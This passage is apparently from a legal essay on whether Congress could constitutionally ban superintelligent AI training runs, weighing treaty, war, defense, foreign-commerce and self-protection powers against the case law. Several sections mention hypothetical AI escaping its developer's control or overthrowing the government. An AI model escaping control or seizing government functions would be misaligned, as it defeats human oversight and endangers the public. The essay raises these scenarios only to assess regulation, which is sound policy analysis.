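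Holmes said the treaty power had limits but did not define them. He noted that this treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution, that the birds only passed through Missouri, and that the national interest in them was very great. Lawfare's *Bond v. United States and the Treaty Power Debate* emphasizes another of his reasons, that the United States could protect the birds only by acting with another country.

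An agreement to halt superintelligence would fit that reasoning well. A country that bans superintelligence alone remains exposed to whatever other countries build, much as Missouri could not protect ducks that spent the summer in Canada. Leahy and Alfour propose that countries inspect one another to enforce an international ban. The other parties to such a treaty would care whether a dangerous model existed, not whether anyone sold it, so the treaty would probably cover in-house training runs directly. Congress could then carry out the treaty with a bare ban, without licensing anything or regulating any market.

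A challenger could answer that a model kept in one building, unlike a migratory bird, does not cross borders. Justice Thomas pointed out in a later case that the federal government's lawyer in *Holland* had left open whether a treaty could protect game that stays permanently in the United States. But the harm from a superintelligence could cross borders even if its owner meant to keep it in one country, and countries have long made treaties about stored weapons.

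### The poisoned doorknob

That later case was *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member country to ban its people from doing what the treaty bans governments from doing. To comply, Congress made it a crime in 1998 to produce, possess or use a toxic chemical except for a peaceful purpose. Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. At least 24 times, Bond went to the friend's home and spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The chemicals slightly burned the friend's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

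Bond asked the U.S. Supreme Court to limit or overrule *Holland*. Chief Justice Roberts avoided the question by holding that the statute did not cover what she had done. He wrote that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over the punishment of purely local crimes unless the statute clearly says so. On the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. Roberts added that the decision would not disturb federal prosecutions for terrorism or "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering."

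Supporters of a training ban would quote that last remark, since they want to prevent mass suffering. It shows that the federal government has a strong interest in such crimes, but not which power supports a law against them when no treaty exists.

A judge could also use *Bond* to narrow a ban that carried out an AI treaty. The chemical weapons law defined its main term so broadly that Roberts relied on the ordinary meaning of "weapon", and a judge could read the precursor test in H.R. 10538 the same way. Congress should therefore say expressly that the ban covers training that a firm does within one state for its own use. The treaty should also define the AI it covers. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a treaty used that phrase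 without defining it, it could be read very broadly or very narrowly.

### Making a treaty and keeping it

Justice Scalia thought the chemical weapons law plainly covered Bond, so he had to decide whether it was constitutional. He and Thomas concluded that it was not, at least as applied to her. The Constitution gives the president the power "to make Treaties" with the Senate's consent. Scalia argued that Congress can help carry out that power by hiring negotiators, or by paying spies to report on what other countries are planning. But he thought that putting an existing treaty into effect is not part of making it, so Congress must rely on its other powers to do that.

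He feared that *Holland* left Congress "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". He suggested that the United States could agree with Latvia that neither country would allow guns near schools, and that Congress could then pass the law the Court struck down in *Lopez*.

If Scalia was right, a superintelligence treaty would add nothing to Congress's power over the in-house run, and the government would have to rely on the commerce power. The main exception might be a self-executing treaty, which takes effect as domestic law without a statute. Scalia worried less about those because the president and two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree on every detail, and Congress could not change the details later by ordinary legislation. That inflexibility would be a serious drawback for an AI treaty, because its compute thresholds would need frequent revision. Under the usual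 view, a treaty also can't create a federal crime by itself.

Ramsey (2015) replies in *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties* that making treaties and enforcing them are inevitably connected. The framers knew from experience that a country known for breaking treaties has trouble making new ones, so a law that enforces today's treaty also helps the president make the next. This argument seems persuasive, especially for AI, because no rival would stop its laboratories in return for a promise Congress could not enforce. Just Security called Scalia's reading "deeply counterintuitive" and noted that a law professor, Nicholas Rosenkranz, first suggested it in 2005, more than two centuries after the states ratified the Constitution.

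Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts only two justices for Scalia's reading. Three justices, Thomas, Scalia and Alito, would have limited the subjects that a treaty may cover. Alito put the limit at "matters of legitimate international concern", and thought that real chemical weapons clearly met this test but Bond's revenge on her friend did not. A treaty against superintelligence would very likely meet the test too, though it might not if it also forbade a hobbyist's training run.

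Lower courts must therefore still follow *Holland*. A ban that carried out a treaty would still have to respect individual rights, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override them.

### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no binding international agreement to halt superintelligence. In September, Senator Sanders (2026) urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared it to the nuclear agreement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. Six days later, the two governments ended a summit by announcing a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

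Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither understanding would stop a company from training a model. Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

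Even a firmer promise between the two presidents would not be a treaty in the constitutional sense unless two-thirds of the senators present approved it. Presidents often make binding agreements with other countries without that vote. *Holland* involved a treaty, and it is unclear whether an agreement made without the Senate's approval could enlarge the powers of Congress.

### A ban that comes before the treaty

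If Congress banned training now, the law would have no treaty behind it, like the 1913 bird law, and the government could not rely on *Holland*. Congress could avoid this problem by making the ban take effect only when a treaty does. It did something similar with the Genocide Convention. The Senate approved that treaty in 1986 on the condition that Congress make genocide a federal crime before the United States formally joined. Congress did so in 1988, and the United States joined a few weeks later. But with a delayed ban, companies could still train AI until the treaty took effect.

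Congress could defend an immediate ban as a way to help the president negotiate a treaty, since a country that had already stopped its own laboratories might be a more believable partner. Scalia's reading supports this argument better than it supports a law passed after the treaty, because he accepted that Congress may help make treaties. But his examples of such help all concerned the government's own staff and spending. If bargaining value were enough to justify a law, Congress could ban anything that another country might want banned.

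It is also uncertain whether a ban would help in negotiations. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress. If the United States had already stopped its own companies, it might have less to offer. Leahy and Alfour support a country banning superintelligence on its own, but they call a one-sided ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament" and prefer agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined. The pause on all advanced systems in H.R. 10538 is closer to what they oppose. A court would probably leave the strategy to Congress, but it might find the connection between a training ban and a nonexistent treaty too speculative.

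### Whiskey and rent

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy. During and after the two world wars, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to use these powers to regulate very local activities.

*Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919) concerned Congress's ban on liquor sales at the end of the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson signed the law on November 21, 1918, ten days after the armistice. It gave dealers a little more than seven months to sell their stock. After that, they could not sell liquor for drinking in the United States until the war was over and the army had demobilized. Congress wanted to conserve manpower and make war production more efficient. A Kentucky company that wanted to sell whiskey from its warehouse argued that the law took its property without compensation and that the emergency had already ended.

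The company had good evidence for its second claim. Wilson had said publicly that the war was over, and trade with Germany had resumed. Justice Brandeis answered that the Senate had refused to ratify the peace treaty, that the government still ran the railroads, and that American troops remained in enemy territory and in Siberia. The army was also still demobilizing, having discharged more than 10,000 enlisted men in the first ten days of that November. Brandeis was willing to assume that the law would lapse once it was no longer needed, but he thought a court could declare that it had lapsed only in "a clear case." A few weeks later, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the Court held that Congress could add new prohibitions after the armistice, including the ban on weak beer.

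Brandeis also rejected the claim for compensation, partly because the law let owners sell their liquor during the grace period and export it afterward. H.R. 10538 gives the owner of a superintelligence no comparable way to recover its value, so *Hamilton* would help the government less if it destroyed a model that had been lawful when its owner trained it.

The Court went further in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948). Congress passed the rent control law at issue in 1947, after President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. The law capped rent increases in certain areas at 15 percent, and Miller had demanded increases of 40 and 60 percent from tenants, according to a summary from Oxford University Press. The Court upheld the law because the war had helped cause the housing shortage and Congress could deal with the war's effects after the fighting stopped.

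Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. Time reported that he called the war power "the most dangerous one to free government in the whole catalogue of powers". Casebriefs' *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* notes that he agreed because the country was still technically at war and had armies abroad.

These cases would be very useful to the government if the United States were at war. The Court did not ask whether the whiskey had crossed a state line or whether Miller's apartments affected a national market. If Congress could stop the sale of whiskey to make munitions workers more efficient, it could surely stop a private training run that would use chips or electricity the military needed.

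### A threat in peacetime

In *Hamilton* and *Woods*, Congress was dealing with the consequences of wars that had already happened, whereas a training ban would address an attack or disaster that has not occurred.

Congress can prepare for a war before one begins. It drafted men in 1940, more than a year before the country entered the Second World War. In *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936), the Court upheld a dam built under a defense law that Congress had passed in 1916, when the United States was still neutral in the First World War. But those laws supplied the armed forces with men and materials, which a training ban would not do. The government would need to describe the ban as a way to keep something dangerous from an enemy.

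The best version of this argument concerns theft. A foreign military could steal the weights of a powerful model, and Congress might reasonably decide that nobody should create such a model until someone can guard it. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies do not require security clearances or follow the rules that protect military technology. But the more direct remedy for those failures is a security law, and the government would have to explain why one would not be enough.

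Opponents could add that a ban would weaken the country's defenses. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because that lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Judges would usually let Congress choose between these views, since *Hamilton* gave Congress wide latitude over defense. But they would notice if military officials testified against the ban.

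The defense argument is much weaker if the danger is an AI system that escapes by accident, because no foreign government or armed group would be behind it. A court could treat the system itself as an enemy. But if the court did so merely because the system might kill many people, Congress could also use the defense power against epidemics and unsafe dams, which would amount to a police power. In peacetime, the defense power would therefore probably support a ban only if Congress could connect the threat from AI with foreign forces or an organized attack on the country.

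### Exports and foreign commerce

Congress has the same express power over commerce with foreign nations as over commerce among the states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court saw some evidence that the founders meant the foreign power to be greater. States have never had much role in foreign trade, so a federal law about it is less likely to intrude on them.

The federal government already uses export controls to limit AI abroad. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions in November 2026 on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a license. Sanders and Casar want to use export controls to help prevent superintelligence everywhere.

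A domestic training run does little to undercut a rule about exporting chips, but it could do much more to undercut a rule about exporting weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. If Congress restored such a rule by statute, Congress could make the larger-scheme argument about a foreign market, because customs officers can't search every internet connection for a file the way they can search a ship for machine guns.

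The firm conducting the in-house run would answer that it exports nothing. Most products are easy to export, and Congress does not normally ban making them in the United States for that reason. The government would need evidence that foreign buyers or spies had obtained models that American firms meant to keep private. The government's argument would be stronger against firms with foreign staff or customers.

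The power to regulate foreign commerce is more useful against American companies that respond to a ban by moving their work abroad. Congress could forbid them to rent computing power abroad for a prohibited training run, or to send their model weights and chips there. Either rule would regulate foreign commerce directly.

### An AI that could overthrow the government

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Supporters could argue that a ban on such systems protects the government's ability to use any of its powers, since a government that has lost control of the country can't deliver the mail or collect taxes.

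No clause gives Congress a general power of self-protection, but several come close. The Constitution lets Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections, and requires the United States to protect each state against invasion. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, the lead opinion said that Congress's power to protect the government from armed rebellion required little discussion. The Court later protected political speech much more strongly, but it did not question that power.

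Under this argument, the sponsors' warnings about catastrophe are evidence of the law's legitimate purpose, whereas under the commerce argument they make a judge suspect a pretext. The argument also suits an in-house training run, because a model can threaten the government without being for sale. Leahy and Alfour fear that powerful AI might help the company that built it seize power, and such a company would have strong reason to keep its best model for itself.

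But the argument supports only part of H.R. 10538. The sponsors' definition also covers systems that only match human performance, and such a system might be a good accountant and translator but be unable to overthrow a government. The pause on systems above 10²⁵ operations is even harder to connect to a coup. The government would have to rely on *Ruppert* to defend it, and a court might find the threshold too far removed from that danger.

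Existing laws against rebellion punish people who plan or attempt one. A firm doing an in-house training run may have no such plan, so the government would have to rely on what its model could do. Congress already bans private possession of biological weapons for a similar reason. But those weapons have hardly any peaceful uses, while AI abilities that could help someone take over a federal agency's computers could also help the agency defend them. The word "undermining" adds to the problem, since critics, lobbyists and foreign broadcasters can all undermine a government. The drafters would do better to name the forcible or unauthorized seizure of federal functions.

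### How far each power reaches

| Power | What the government would need | How well it reaches the in-house run |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | A ratified treaty that requires the ban | Very well, even with a bare ban, as long as *Holland* stands |
| War | An actual war or its aftereffects | Very well in wartime |
| Peacetime defense | Evidence that foreign forces would steal or use the model | Moderately well, but poorly if the only danger is an accident |
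| Foreign commerce | Export rules that private training would undercut | Poorly, unless weights are likely to leave the country |
| Self-protection | Evidence that the model could seize federal functions | Well for the most dangerous systems, poorly for the rest |

A treaty would give the ban its strongest support, but none exists. Without a treaty or a war, the self-protection argument fits the in-house training run better than the foreign commerce argument does, though judges have far less experience with self-protection arguments.

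### Using several powers together

The government can defend a law under more than one power. In *McCulloch*, Marshall derived Congress's power to create the bank from its powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce, wage war and raise armies, because a bank could help with all of them. When the Supreme Court upheld paper money in the *Legal Tender Cases* (1871), it said explicitly that a federal power may be "deduced fairly from more than one of the substantive powers" in the Constitution.

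Combining federal powers would help a training ban most where one power covers a case that another does not. An escaped model that attacked a federal agency might not undermine a law about sales, but it would threaten the government. A foreign spy who copied a model's weights might do little to the American market but would defeat an export control. The ban could rest on the commerce power when a firm trains a model for sale, on the defense powers when a foreign military wants the weights, and on the government's power to protect itself when a model could seize federal systems.

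Citing more powers does less to support the weakest step in the argument, the prediction that a private model will leave the firm's control. The commerce, export and theft arguments all depend on that prediction, and so does the self-protection argument, except when the firm itself wants to seize power. A judge who found the evidence for the prediction too thin would not be persuaded by an appeal to four powers instead of one. The judge might even become more suspicious, because a government that cites every power it has may seem to be claiming unlimited power.

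Congress should still write findings for each power that the ban would help carry out, and the Department of Justice should raise all of those powers in the trial court. In *Bond*, the government gave up the commerce argument early, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* notes that the question was therefore not before the Supreme Court. Justice Alito then voted to reverse the conviction on constitutional grounds because the treaty power was the only one he could consider. The government has left itself in much the same position in *McNutt*.
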